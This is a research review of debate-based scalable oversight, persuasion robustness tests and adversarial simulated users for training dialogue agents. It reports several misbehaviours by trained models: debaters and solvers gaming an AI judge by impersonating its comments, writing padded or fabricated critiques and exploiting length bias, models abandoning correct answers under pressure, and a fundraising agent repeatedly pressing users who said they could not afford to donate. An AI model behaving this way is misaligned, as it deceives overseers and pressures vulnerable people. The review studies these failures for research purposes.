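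The term "multi-agent debate" often refers to several models comparing and revising their answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) treats this process as a search for consensus, and *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses GRPO to train models for it, rewarding correct answers and well-judged confidence. These agents are not adversaries because they gain nothing from each other's mistakes.

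### Why a lie should lose

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every step of an argument, while an honest opponent needs to expose only one bad step.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked how many primes there are up to 100. The judge can add, subtract and check whether one number is prime, but cannot count all the primes. The right answer is 25, and Alice says 26. She must also say how many of them are no larger than 50. If she gives the true figure, 15, she is claiming 11 primes in the upper half, where there are only 10. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. After about seven splits she is claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime, which the judge can disprove by dividing it by 7. If Alice had said 25 and told the truth throughout,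 Bob would have had no false half to point to.

Irving and colleagues proved that a debate between perfect players would let a judge with limited computing time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent to challenge the answer, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, a class most computer scientists believe is smaller.

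Irving and colleagues discuss several reasons why real debates may not work like this. The judge has to be able to settle the last disputed step, which may be impossible if it depends on an unfamiliar concept or on many weak pieces of evidence taken together. People also tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so they may still believe a popular falsehood after a good rebuttal. Training may also cycle, with both debaters becoming honest and losing the ability to expose lies, until one of them starts lying and wins for a while.

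In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. Many later experiments assign one debater the wrong answer. This guarantees disagreement but rewards that debater for defending a falsehood well.

### Debaters trained by self-play

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training language models to debate could make a judge more accurate. The models debated multiple-choice questions about short stories. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

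The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, which the researchers first fine-tuned on debates by people and by GPT-4. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. Before that fine-tuning, it sided with a lone persuader 72% of the time, although the persuader was right only half the time.

The self-play training used a variant of DPO. At each of its two turns, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches, which produced four versions of the debate. The reward r for a speech was the judge's final confidence in the debater's side, averaged over the versions that followed from that speech. Ordinary DPO uses only the fact that one speech did better. The variant also tells the model how strongly to prefer speech y₀ to speech y₁:

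$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,[\,r(y_0)-r(y_1)\,]\big)$$

where γ was 7 for debate. Suppose the two versions that follow one opening leave the judge 80% and 60% confident, and the two that follow the other leave it 50% and 30% confident. The openings are worth 0.7 and 0.4, so the model should prefer the first with probability σ(2.1), or 0.89. Arnesen and colleagues did this twice, adding 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions each time.

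The trained debater won 82.5% of debates against the version from before self-play. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the trained debater argued than when two copies of the earlier version did. The gain is small, but training had not rewarded the debaters for making the judge accurate.

For comparison, the researchers trained a persuader, which they call a consultant, to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. Training made the consultant more convincing but didn't make the judge more accurate. They also gave the judge two consultants, one for each answer. The table shows the judge's accuracy, averaged over versions from different stages of training.

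| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, in separate judgments that the researchers averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing two consultants argue opposite sides, without either having read the other's speech, accounts for seven of the nine points of accuracy between a single consultant and a debate. Debates with one speech per side, and so no replies, also led to verdicts as accurate as those from longer debates. Refutation, the core of the original argument for debate, therefore contributed little here. The extra evidence may have mattered more. Self-play nearly doubled the number of words debaters quoted from the story, while the consultant quoted less as training went on.

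### When debate helps a weaker judge

Because the story is hidden from the judge, the debaters have something useful to tell it, and other experiments suggest that this matters. As Arnesen and colleagues recount, Khan and colleagues (2024) also found that debate beat consultancy. The gap grew as the debaters became more skilled, though the trend was unclear for debaters at the level of GPT-4. Their judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so consultancy was an easy baseline to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit on reading tasks but not on other tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

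Newer models have produced better results without a hidden text. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested untrained pairs, such as Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge, on code, logic and mathematics. Debate beat consultancy if the judge was above a minimum level of ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by the same researchers, found that the debaters also have to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge benefits only if it can follow the argument and still has something to learn from it.

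People may benefit from debate more than language models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate a copy of itself about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a consultant left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Judging by the percentages, the debate group had only 92 people, so the final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Debate seems to have undone much of the harm from the false beliefs, but it did not make these people reliable judges.

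Among the language models that judged the same debates without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% without the debate to 90.4% with it. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Training a solver against a critic

The experiments described so far that came after Arnesen and colleagues' all kept the debaters' weights fixed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters by reinforcement learning, using a version of the game that doesn't assign anyone an answer. Alice solves a mathematics problem, and Bob argues that her solution is wrong. Both are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts. The judge, a weaker model called Flash Lite whose weights stay frozen, votes eight times on each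 solution. If six votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to fool the judge, for example by writing comments in her solution that looked like the judge's. At 30% of the way through training, such comments appeared about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

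With Bob in the game, the judge remained good at telling right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. The two-point gain over training without Bob is modest, but the stability matters more because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. However, debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch improved Alice's solutions, so some of the delay in cheating may reflect slower learning.

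Bob also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards length. In early experiments, he wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words or fewer, and they think that without such restrictions, debate training probably teaches debaters to fool the judge by default. Even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, Bob learned to attack them because he was rewarded for doing so.

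Cheating was worse with a judge that could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, using bold type and capitals. Letting Alice write a rebuttal brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the ordinary judge. But she used the rebuttal to shout back at Bob, so the extra round did not make the debate more honest.

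It is less certain that Bob has to learn too. In preliminary experiments, using a frozen critic worked no better than using none, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that training both sides together is essential. But they also cite evidence that optimising the critic added little in a method that needs less compute, which samples many debates and keeps the best instead of updating the models' weights.

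Another of their experiments bears on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. They trained Bob on a fixed set of solutions, using the correct answers to guide training. Bob quickly learned to classify the solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the true verdict. Classifying the solutions was apparently much easier for Bob than persuading this judge.

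### How to tell whether the debaters have learned the judge

A debater's rising win rate against its older versions is not evidence that it has learned to argue for the truth, because it can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. If the judge prefers long speeches, both debaters can learn to speak at length and become more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. They can also learn to forge quotations, which probably helps the dishonest debater more, because the honest one can use real quotations.

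When the answers are known, researchers can track how accurate the judge's verdicts are during training, as Kenton and colleagues did. This check would have exposed Alice's impersonations, but it can't be used on the questions debate is meant for, where nobody has the answers.

Another check is to show the same speeches to a different judge. Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4o, which they had not fine-tuned for judging. Across versions of the debater, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, which argue without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that the consultant had learned what convinced one particular judge. The debate result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the judges chose the right answers. Both judges come from the same company and may share weaknesses, such as a preference for long speeches, that would lead them to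 agree even when they are wrong.

Human judges would be a stronger check, because people are less likely to share a language model's blind spots. The tester could give both the training judge and people debates from before and after training, on questions with known answers, and count how often the wrong side wins. If the wrong side's share of wins fell from 30% to 20% with the training judge but rose from 30% to 35% with people, the debaters would have learned something about that judge that doesn't help people find the right answer. Neither Arnesen and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues report this test, so nobody knows whether their trained debaters would lead people towards the truth.

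Human judges have biases, which combining several judges' verdicts might partly cancel out. When Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. No method of combining verdicts significantly improved the accuracy of panels of language models. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. In panels of different models, this pattern reversed. Adding copies of the same judge is therefore a poor defence against a debater who has learned that judge's weaknesses.

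### Arguing against a right answer

An opponent can also test a system without a judge, by arguing against the system's answer to a question to see whether it gives way. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, trained adversaries got models to disown correct facts this way. But a test that counts only abandoned correct answers favors stubborn systems. A hotel agent, for example, also has to listen when a customer rightly points out that it has misread the cancellation terms.

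In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a system first gets 60 right and 40 wrong. An opponent then argues against the 60 right answers and offers a valid correction for each of the 40 wrong ones.

| System | Right answers kept | Valid corrections accepted | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its mind | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 50% |
| Always gives way | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 50% |
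| Weighs the argument, imperfectly | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 80% |

The first system passes half of the test perfectly, and so does the second. Neither pays any attention to what the opponent says.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) measures both errors with a test called DuET-PD. It uses 1,300 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, and 946 safety questions from SALAD-Bench, each with one safe answer. If the model answers correctly, it receives up to three messages arguing for a plausible wrong answer; if it answers incorrectly, the messages argue for the right one. Some messages only assert the answer, while others add reasoning, evidence, an endorsement from an expert or institution, or an emotional appeal. The model answers again after each message.

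Let A₀ be the share of all questions that the model gets right at first, and g the share of those right answers that it gives up. Its accuracy after misleading messages is then

$$A_{\text{misled}} = A_0\,(1-g)$$

GPT-4o first answered 55.9% of the knowledge questions correctly and gave up 51.1% of those answers, leaving 27.3% of all questions right after three messages. It therefore kept about half of its correct answers, although Tan and colleagues describe it as keeping its correct answer in only 27.3% of cases. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B agreed with almost anything, giving up 96.7% of its right answers and accepting 98.7% of the corrections.

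Better arguments did not help the models tell truth from falsehood. On average, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini accepted 7.7 percentage points more of the corrections and 8.7 points more of the falsehoods when evidence was added to a bare assertion. The smaller open models gave up their right answers even when the message only repeated the wrong one, and did so slightly less often when it included evidence.

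### Training a model to resist and to relent

Tan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, using half the questions for training and half for testing. In one version, the preferred replies always refuted a misleading message. The other version, which they call Holistic DPO, also included valid corrections, which the preferred replies accepted. GPT-4o-mini wrote the preferred replies. The table shows percentages after three messages.

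| Model | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: corrections accepted | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Trained only to resist | 6.6 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Holistic DPO | 73.5 | 89.4 | 14.0 | 70.3 |

Training only on resistance to persuasion produced a system that almost never changed its answers. Such a system would score very well on a test that contained only misleading arguments.

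Holistic DPO worked well on the safety questions. The model abandoned far fewer right answers and accepted corrections almost as often as before. Its accuracy after misleading messages rose from 4.2% to 76.5%, a result highlighted in the abstract. The method worked much less well on the knowledge questions, where the model still abandoned nearly three-quarters of its right answers. The share of corrections accepted minus the share of right answers abandoned is a rough measure of how well the model distinguishes good arguments from bad. It rose from 2 to 16 points on knowledge questions and from −23 to 56 on safety questions.

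The difference may arise because a model can often recognise the safe option without weighing the argument. Training raised the model's initial accuracy on safety questions from 72.0% to 89.0%, which fits this explanation, but left its accuracy on knowledge questions unchanged. A model that doesn't know a fact has to judge the argument itself, and an 8-billion-parameter model may not be able to.

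The messages were also written in advance, so the opponent never responded to what the model said. The same methods produced the messages for training and testing, and nobody had optimised them against the trained model. Holistic DPO could fail against an adversary that adapts, or even one that argues in a different style.

Later experiments suggest that a fixed set of weak arguments makes the test too easy. In an experiment in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the user suggested a wrong answer along with the problem. The suggestions did the most damage when they came with a plausible but mistaken justification produced by another model. Every model tested lost accuracy.

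*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one a regressive flip, and the reverse a progressive flip. Its tests present the model with generated justifications and citations for both right and wrong answers. A progressive flip does not always reflect good reasoning, because a model that trusts any citation will switch to the right answer whenever a citation supports it.

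The opponent may also say only "I don't think that's correct", which gives the model no new information. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such challenges made models abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that they could help a model correct itself if it could reason before answering again, and that the balance between abandoning right answers and keeping wrong ones depended on how long the reply could be. A service agent that has to answer in one line may therefore seem easier to sway than the same model with room to check its work. Testers should allow it the same reply length it will have with customers.

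## Training the system against a user that learns to resist

A test only needs to expose failures, but a training partner must also give the system some way to succeed. A simulated donor who refuses 95% of a fundraising agent's appeals makes a revealing test but a poor training partner if the reward records only whether the donor gave. With GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward, and at this refusal rate, all the appeals fail in about two-thirds of groups of eight. If the donor refuses half the appeals, fewer than 1% of groups have eight identical results. But once the agent improves enough to succeed 90% of the time, 43% of groups contain only successes, and the agent learns nothing from those either.

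The partner therefore has to become more difficult as the agent improves. Researchers have tried varying the users, making one user less patient on a schedule, and letting the user learn to resist.

### Forty users who never change

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Strength Lies in Differences!*, objected that most persuasion and bargaining systems had trained with a single simulated user. They trained their own system, TRIP, with 40 simulated users. GPT-4 wrote the personas, each combining a personality trait such as agreeableness with a style of making decisions. The users' prompts also listed ways to resist, such as doubting the charity, claiming to be short of money or stalling. None of the 40 users changed during training.

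TRIP's training is also narrow. Reinforcement learning changes only a small planner, which at each turn picks a tactic, such as an emotional appeal or a counter-offer, from a fixed list. A language model then puts the tactic into words.

On charity persuasion, TRIP succeeded in 55.3% of test conversations, compared with 47.3% for a version trained with ten personas and 44.0% for a version trained with one user who had no persona. In price bargaining the figures were 68.9%, 67.0% and 57.7%, in the same order. The 300 test users were generated in the same way as the 40 training users. The full version had therefore trained with users similar to those in the test, while the single-user version had not, so part of the gain may come from familiarity.

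The training curves are better evidence for using varied simulated users. An older planner that practised with one simulator improved quickly, but after about 600 conversations it got worse at bargaining with the varied test users. Training with 40 simulated users brought slower improvement for the first 400 conversations but better results after about 500. TRIP also did better than two baselines when tested with 20 paid online workers, in 50 conversations per agent.

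### A resister with the opposite reward

In *Battling against Tough Resister*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) train the resisting user as well as the persuading system. Their method, GAIA, gives each side a trainable planner that picks its persuasive or resisting tactics, while language models with fixed weights write the sentences. The game is zero-sum, so if the persuader's total reward is R, the resister's is −R.

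The persuader earns 1 for a donation and −1 for failure, and loses 0.1 per turn. In bargaining, the reward for a deal depends on the price. Take a road bike that the seller hopes to sell for $285 and the buyer hopes to get for $142. By the formula in the paper's appendix, a deal at $200 is worth

$$\frac{200-285}{142-285} = 0.59$$

to the buyer, and so −0.59 to the seller. A deal at the seller's own $285 is worth 0 to both. If the talks fail, the buyer gets −1 and the seller gets +1. Leaving the turn penalty aside, the seller does better by refusing than by selling at the full price it wanted, and the turn penalty makes stalling pay as well. This is the old trouble with rewarding a bargainer for its opponent's loss.

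GAIA's design probably limits the damage, because the seller's planner can choose only among eight tactics, such as self-pity or hesitation, and the GPT-3.5 model that writes its lines can still accept an offer.

Wang and colleagues also saved several resisters at different stages of their supervised training and had the persuader practise against this pool. The paper offers a proof that a more varied pool raises the persuader's worst-case result, but the proof assumes that the worst case improves in proportion to the pool's entropy, a measure of its variety, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. The experiments are more informative. Training with a single resister instead of the pool lowered success by 2.8 percentage points in bargaining and by 1.0 in a task where the agent tries to talk someone out of hateful views. Removing the resister's planner lowered success by 5.7 and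 5.1 points respectively, so the opponent's ability to adapt seems to have mattered more than the pool's variety.

Training stops when the two sides reach an approximate equilibrium. Write π for the persuader's policy, μ for the resister's, and V for the persuader's expected reward. The pair (π*, μ*) qualifies if, for every alternative π and μ,

$$V(\pi,\mu^*)-\epsilon \;\le\; V(\pi^*,\mu^*) \;\le\; V(\pi^*,\mu)+\epsilon$$

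so neither side can gain more than ε by changing alone. To check this, the researchers train the persuader further while the resister stays fixed, then the reverse, and see how much V moves. Passing the check shows only that a bit more training by the same method found nothing better. A resister free to write its own sentences might find plenty.

In the hate-speech task, GAIA succeeded with 60.3% of weak resisters and 49.2% of tough ones, compared with 57.7% and 44.1% for TRIP, so its advantage grew from 2.6 points to 5.1. Five annotators also bargained with the agents in person, and GAIA succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 54% for TRIP and 48% for the older single-user planner. With 188 test cases, the lead over TRIP is about nine conversations, which could be luck.

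### A user who loses patience on schedule

Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, took a more cautious route while training a chat companion for players of an online game. Their simulated user is a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from real players' conversations, including when players leave. Its weights then stay frozen. Before each reply the model gives a probability P that the user will end the chat, and the companion's immediate reward is

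$$r = 1-\min(2\alpha P,\,1), \qquad \alpha = 1 + 0.02\left\lfloor \frac{\text{training steps}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

At the start α is 1, so a 40% chance of leaving gives a reward of 0.2. After 100 steps α is 1.2, and the same 40% gives only 0.04. The user has become harder to keep without learning anything about the companion's weaknesses.

A second change, which gives AT-GRPO its name, is that the program simulates several short continuations of each of eight candidate replies. These run up to five exchanges early in the chat and fewer later on. A reply's score is 30% its immediate reward and 70% the average reward at the ends of its continuations, so a question that helps three turns later gets some credit.

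Gradually reducing the simulated user's patience lengthened the average chat from 4.12 exchanges to 4.47, and the look-ahead reward later raised the average from 4.53 to 5.23. If patience shrank too fast, users left before the companion could explore, and if it shrank too slowly, the companion was under little pressure to improve.

Five experts then played difficult users and rated the replies from 1 to 4.

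| Kind of user | Supervised training only | GRPO | AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts themselves | 3.56 | 3.68 | 3.76 |
| Hostile | 3.76 | 3.84 | 3.87 |
| Tries to get harmful content | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| In crisis, or threatening self-harm | 3.92 | 3.95 | 3.95 |

AT-GRPO ties with GRPO on two of the four types and does only slightly better on the other two, although the paper describes it as better on every type. The test doesn't show whether the impatient user caused these gains, because AT-GRPO also changed how replies earn reward. The reward for keeping people talking lengthened ordinary chats, which were longest with the AT-GRPO companion, at an average of 4.95 exchanges. But people rated that companion no more engaging than the version with supervised training only (2.77 against 2.79).

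### MASP and the user's state of mind

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, training what both the system and the user say. In their method, Mentalized Adversarial Self-Play (MASP), both sides start from Qwen3, in a 4-billion- or 0.6-billion-parameter version, and first learn to imitate human conversations. The two sides have separate policies, so this is co-training.

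Earlier work had applied self-play to training for multi-turn dialogue, although the MASP paper claims to be the first. GAIA had trained a persuader and a resister against each other, and Cheng, Wei and Hsieh co-trained a negotiator with an adversary in 2019. In an appendix, the MASP paper acknowledges that earlier work used self-play and narrows its claim to combining adversarial training with an explicit, changing model of the user's mind.

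That model consists of three short texts that describe what the user believes, wants and intends, and three numbers for receptivity (0 to 1), confidence (0 to 1) and mood (−1 to 1). GPT-4o wrote such descriptions for thousands of points in human conversations, and two smaller models learned from them.

- The **teacher** reads the conversation, the goal and any profile of the user. After its training it never changes, and its estimate z determines the rewards.
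- The **student** reads only the conversation. Its estimate ẑ goes into the system's prompt, in the form of the closest matching description from the human conversations.

The split keeps the system from seeing the state its reward depends on, so it has to work out from the conversation who it is dealing with. People who checked 160 of GPT-4o's descriptions found them accurate, with average scores above 4.5 out of 5 for the texts. They did not check the teacher's estimates, which the rewards use.

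Each task has a target state z*. In Persuasion for Good, the target user trusts the charity, wants to help children and intends to donate now, with a receptivity of 1.0, a confidence of 0.8 and a mood of 0.5. Progress s measures how far the user has moved from their own starting state z₀ in the direction of the target. With m for the movement so far (z − z₀) and v for the whole gap (z* − z₀), it is

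$$s = \frac{m^\top A\,v}{v^\top A\,v}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The value of s is 0 at the start and 1 at the target. Measuring from each user's starting point makes sense because a hostile user who softens a little has changed more than a friendly one who was ready to give from the start.

The matrix A sets how much each part of the state counts, and the printed formula gives the three texts very little weight. The researchers turn each text into a vector of length 1 with d coordinates, and A divides the texts' contribution to the squared distance by 3d. For Qwen3-4B, d is 2,560. Even if all three vectors reversed direction, they would add only 0.0016 to the squared distance, as much as a change of 0.04 in receptivity. If the code follows the formula, the rewards depend almost entirely on the three numbers and barely on the user's beliefs, desires and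 intentions. The texts can still influence what both sides say, because they appear in the prompts.

### One turn in numbers

The system earns reward for progress and loses some for misjudging the user. The user loses reward for progress and gains some for replies that an LLM judge considers rational:

$$r^{S}_t = w_{\text{prog}}\,\Delta s_t - w_{\text{inf}}\,\lVert \hat z_t - z_t\rVert_A^2$$

$$r^{U}_t = -\,w_{\text{prog}}\,\Delta s_t + w_{\text{rat}}\,q_t$$

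Here Δs is the change in progress over the turn, and q is +1 for a rational reply, −1 for an irrational one and 0 if the judge's answer is unreadable. For Persuasion for Good, the weights are 1.0 for progress, 0.25 for misjudging the user and 0.5 for rationality.

Take an invented user who starts with a receptivity of 0.2, a confidence of 0.8 and a mood of −0.1. Ignoring the texts, the gap to the target is (0.8, 0, 0.6). Its squared length is exactly 1, so

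$$s = 0.8\,(\text{receptivity}-0.2) + 0.6\,(\text{mood}+0.1)$$

A few messages in, the teacher rates receptivity at 0.3 and mood at 0.0, so s = 0.14. The user asks where the money goes. The system explains how the charity spends it, and the user answers, "OK, that's more than I expected. How would I give?" The teacher now rates receptivity at 0.6 and mood at 0.2, so s = 0.50 and the turn's progress is 0.36.

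Before the system spoke, the student had predicted 0.5 for receptivity and 0.2 for mood. Its squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, which lowers the system's reward by 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02, to 0.34. If the judge finds the user's reply rational, the user's reward is −0.36 + 0.5 = 0.14.

### Whether the user gains by yielding to a good reason

Liu and colleagues say the user's reward favours resisting when that is warranted and yielding when change is justified. The formula doesn't quite do that, because its first term penalises all progress, justified or not. The table compares four possible replies to the same explanation.

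| User's reply | Progress | Judge's verdict | User's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warms to the idea | 0.36 | Rational | 0.14 |
| Warms to the idea | 0.36 | Irrational | −0.86 |
| Holds out | 0 | Rational | 0.50 |
| Holds out | 0 | Irrational | −0.50 |

The user scores higher by refusing with an excuse the judge accepts, such as "I'd want to look at my budget first", than by yielding. Raising the rationality weight to 5 would leave the gap between these two replies at 0.36, since both receive the same bonus. Yielding does score higher than a refusal the judge recognizes as stubborn, so the user's best strategy is to find an excuse that sounds sensible and to yield only when none is available.

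The user also earns the bonus with every reply, which favours long conversations. A user who moves all the way to the target over three rational replies collects about 0.5 in total. A user who holds out plausibly for eight replies collects about 3.6, even after the training discounts later rewards. This assumes that training conversations stop once the user agrees, as the test conversations do.

The judge's instructions allow such excuses. The judge receives the latest exchange and the user's estimated state of mind, and must decide whether a user in that state could rationally have replied this way. If the user has already sounded unreceptive, the estimated state is unreceptive too, which makes a refusal look more consistent. The judge is also supposed to assess whether the system gave a "concrete and honest" reason, but it cannot check whether the reason is true.

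On the other three tasks (emotional support, empathetic conversation and CraigslistBargain), the rationality weight is zero, so nothing in the user's reward favours yielding. Only a penalty for drifting from the model trained to imitate people limits the user's resistance, and the system has the same kind of penalty.

### How the two sides take turns

Each round of MASP's training has three steps.

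1. The user stays fixed. The two sides hold conversations, and GRPO updates the system.
2. The updated system stays fixed. They hold new conversations, and GRPO updates the user.
3. The student trains on these conversations, mixed with human ones, so that its estimates keep up with the changing user.

For Persuasion for Good, there are 100 such rounds of 80 conversations each. Each learner's partner stays fixed within a step but has changed by the next round.

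Liu and colleagues divide the turns they collect into groups of eight, but they don't say whether the turns in a group share a starting point, as they normally do in GRPO. Different starting points could weaken the updates, because an appeal could then score above its group's average if it was made to an easier user or early in a conversation that later went well.

### What the training achieved

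The main test uses 99 conversations from Persuasion for Good, each with at most eight exchanges. The "soft" user imitates people, and the "hard" user has learned to resist.

Liu and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the rationality-constrained success rate. If a conversation first succeeds at exchange τ, it counts only when the user's replies up to then were rational enough:

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} q_t \;\ge\; 0.70$$

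A single irrational reply disqualifies any success within six exchanges, because even five rational replies and one irrational one average only 0.67. This is meant to discount successes against users who gave in for no reason.

| Qwen3-4B system | Success, soft user | Rational success, soft user | Success, hard user | Rational success, hard user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASP | 0.859 | 0.556 | 0.788 | 0.566 |
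| Planner-only | 0.677 | 0.434 | 0.616 | 0.384 |
| Supervised training | 0.616 | 0.384 | 0.576 | 0.455 |
| MASP without its scaffold | 0.606 | 0.404 | 0.626 | 0.394 |

With the hard user, MASP's success rate is 17.2 points higher than the planner-only baseline's (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 29.3) and 21.2 points higher than supervised training's (9.1 to 33.3). On rational success, MASP leads planner-only by 18.2 points (4.0 to 32.3) and supervised training by 11.1 points (−2.0 to 24.2), though the latter interval includes zero. MASP won 78 conversations and the supervised system won 57, but 22 of MASP's wins failed the rationality check, compared with 12 of the supervised system's. About half of MASP's extra wins therefore came from users who, according to the judge, gave in without good reason. The intervals account for the choice of test conversations but not for chance effects in a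 single training run.

The rationality check is also noisier than the agreement rate on single replies suggests. People agreed with the judge on 91.8% of individual replies, but a conversation must pass on nearly every reply to count as a success. If the disagreements are independent, people and the judge would agree on all four replies of a four-exchange conversation only 71% of the time.

The last row of the table best shows the effect of the training, because it leaves out the hand-built scaffold that otherwise helps MASP with these users. The scaffold guides the opening, so that the system introduces the charity and finds out where the user stands, and prompts it to ask for the donation at a suitable moment. Without the scaffold, the trained system succeeds with 60.6% of soft users, one conversation fewer than the supervised system, which has no scaffold either. With hard users, it succeeds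 in five more conversations than the supervised system, but six fewer of its successes pass the rationality check. The 100 rounds of adversarial training therefore produced no clear improvement on their own.

The scaffold doesn't explain all of MASP's success, since planner-only has it too and does much worse. The training and the scaffold seem to work only together. Perhaps the training improved the middle of the conversation, but the system still needs help opening and closing it. The opening guide appears to stop the system from rushing. Without it, MASP still won 72.7% of conversations with hard users, but its rational success fell by half to 28.3%.

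Neither baseline had any reinforcement learning, so the results can't separate the benefit of a user that learns to resist from the benefit of practising against any user. Training a system with GRPO for the same 100 rounds against the frozen soft user would separate the two. GAIA's test without the resister's planner comes closer to this comparison, and in that test the adaptive opponent added about five points rather than 17.

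The choice of test users also favours MASP. It trained against the hard user, while the baselines meet that user for the first time. The soft user is the model from which MASP's training partner began. Liu and colleagues report a further test with three simulators, where MASP averages 79.5% and never falls below 73.7%, and they take this as evidence that it didn't just fit one simulator. They don't identify the three, but the published averages match exactly if two are the soft and hard users again. If so, MASP succeeded in 73 conversations with the third user, compared with 68 for planner-only and 54 for the supervised system. Its lead over planner-only would then shrink from 17 or 18 points to five with the one user that might be new. MASP would keep a larger lead on rational success, with 56 conversations against 42.

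Of the 21 hard users who never agreed to donate, eight had money troubles, and the system repeatedly pressed ten. It sometimes kept asking after the user had clearly said they couldn't afford to donate. It should have thanked them and stopped, but it got no reward for stopping.

### Running the contest

In MASP the user updates after the system, so when training ends, the final user has adapted to the final system, but the system has never practised against that user. This makes a test against the final user slightly harsher than if the user had updated first, though one update changes little. The number of updates on each side probably matters more than their order, but none of these projects varied it. Giving both sides the same number of updates is a reasonable start. A developer could then watch the system's success rate in training and pause whichever side is winning, for instance by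 holding the user fixed when success drops below 30% and the system fixed when it rises above 70%.

Keeping earlier users in training takes little extra work and helps prevent the system from forgetting how to handle ordinary users. GAIA draws its resisting users from a pool, while MASP's system trains only against the current user and so runs this risk.

To keep resistance rational, the reward has to treat justified progress differently from the rest. Suppose a separate judge sets g to 1 when the system's last message gave a good, honest reason to reconsider, and to 0 otherwise. The user's reward could then be

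$$r^{U}_t = -\,w_{\text{prog}}\,(1-g_t)\,\Delta s_t + w_{\text{rat}}\,q_t$$

In the worked turn, g is 1, so the penalty for progress is zero. Warming to the idea now earns 0.5, the same as a refusal that the judge accepts. The user no longer gains by inventing excuses, and the pressure towards human-like replies can determine which response it gives. None of these papers tests such a reward. It depends heavily on the judge of reasons, which would need access to the facts. Otherwise, the system could win by making up an impressive statistic. Giving the user extra reward for yielding looks riskier, because both sides would then gain from fooling the judge together.

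A user that has become impossible refuses whatever the system says. The system's success rate can also fall because the user has found a real weakness, so a falling rate alone doesn't prove that the user is impossible. A better check is to send the user either a strong reason or an empty one, such as "please, it's important", at the same point in many conversations. If the user agrees equally often after both, its answers don't depend on the quality of the reason. The same check catches a user that accepts everything.

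Several MASP results suggest that the user stayed too easy. In the three rounds of Persuasion for Good for which the paper gives training curves, the system's success rose from 45% to 71%, so the user's resistance improved more slowly than the system's persuasion. By the end, the user trained to resist had reduced the supervised system's successes by only four out of 99. In emotional support, the 0.6-billion-parameter MASP system needed an average of 2.11 exchanges with the soft user and only 1.65 with the supposedly hard one.

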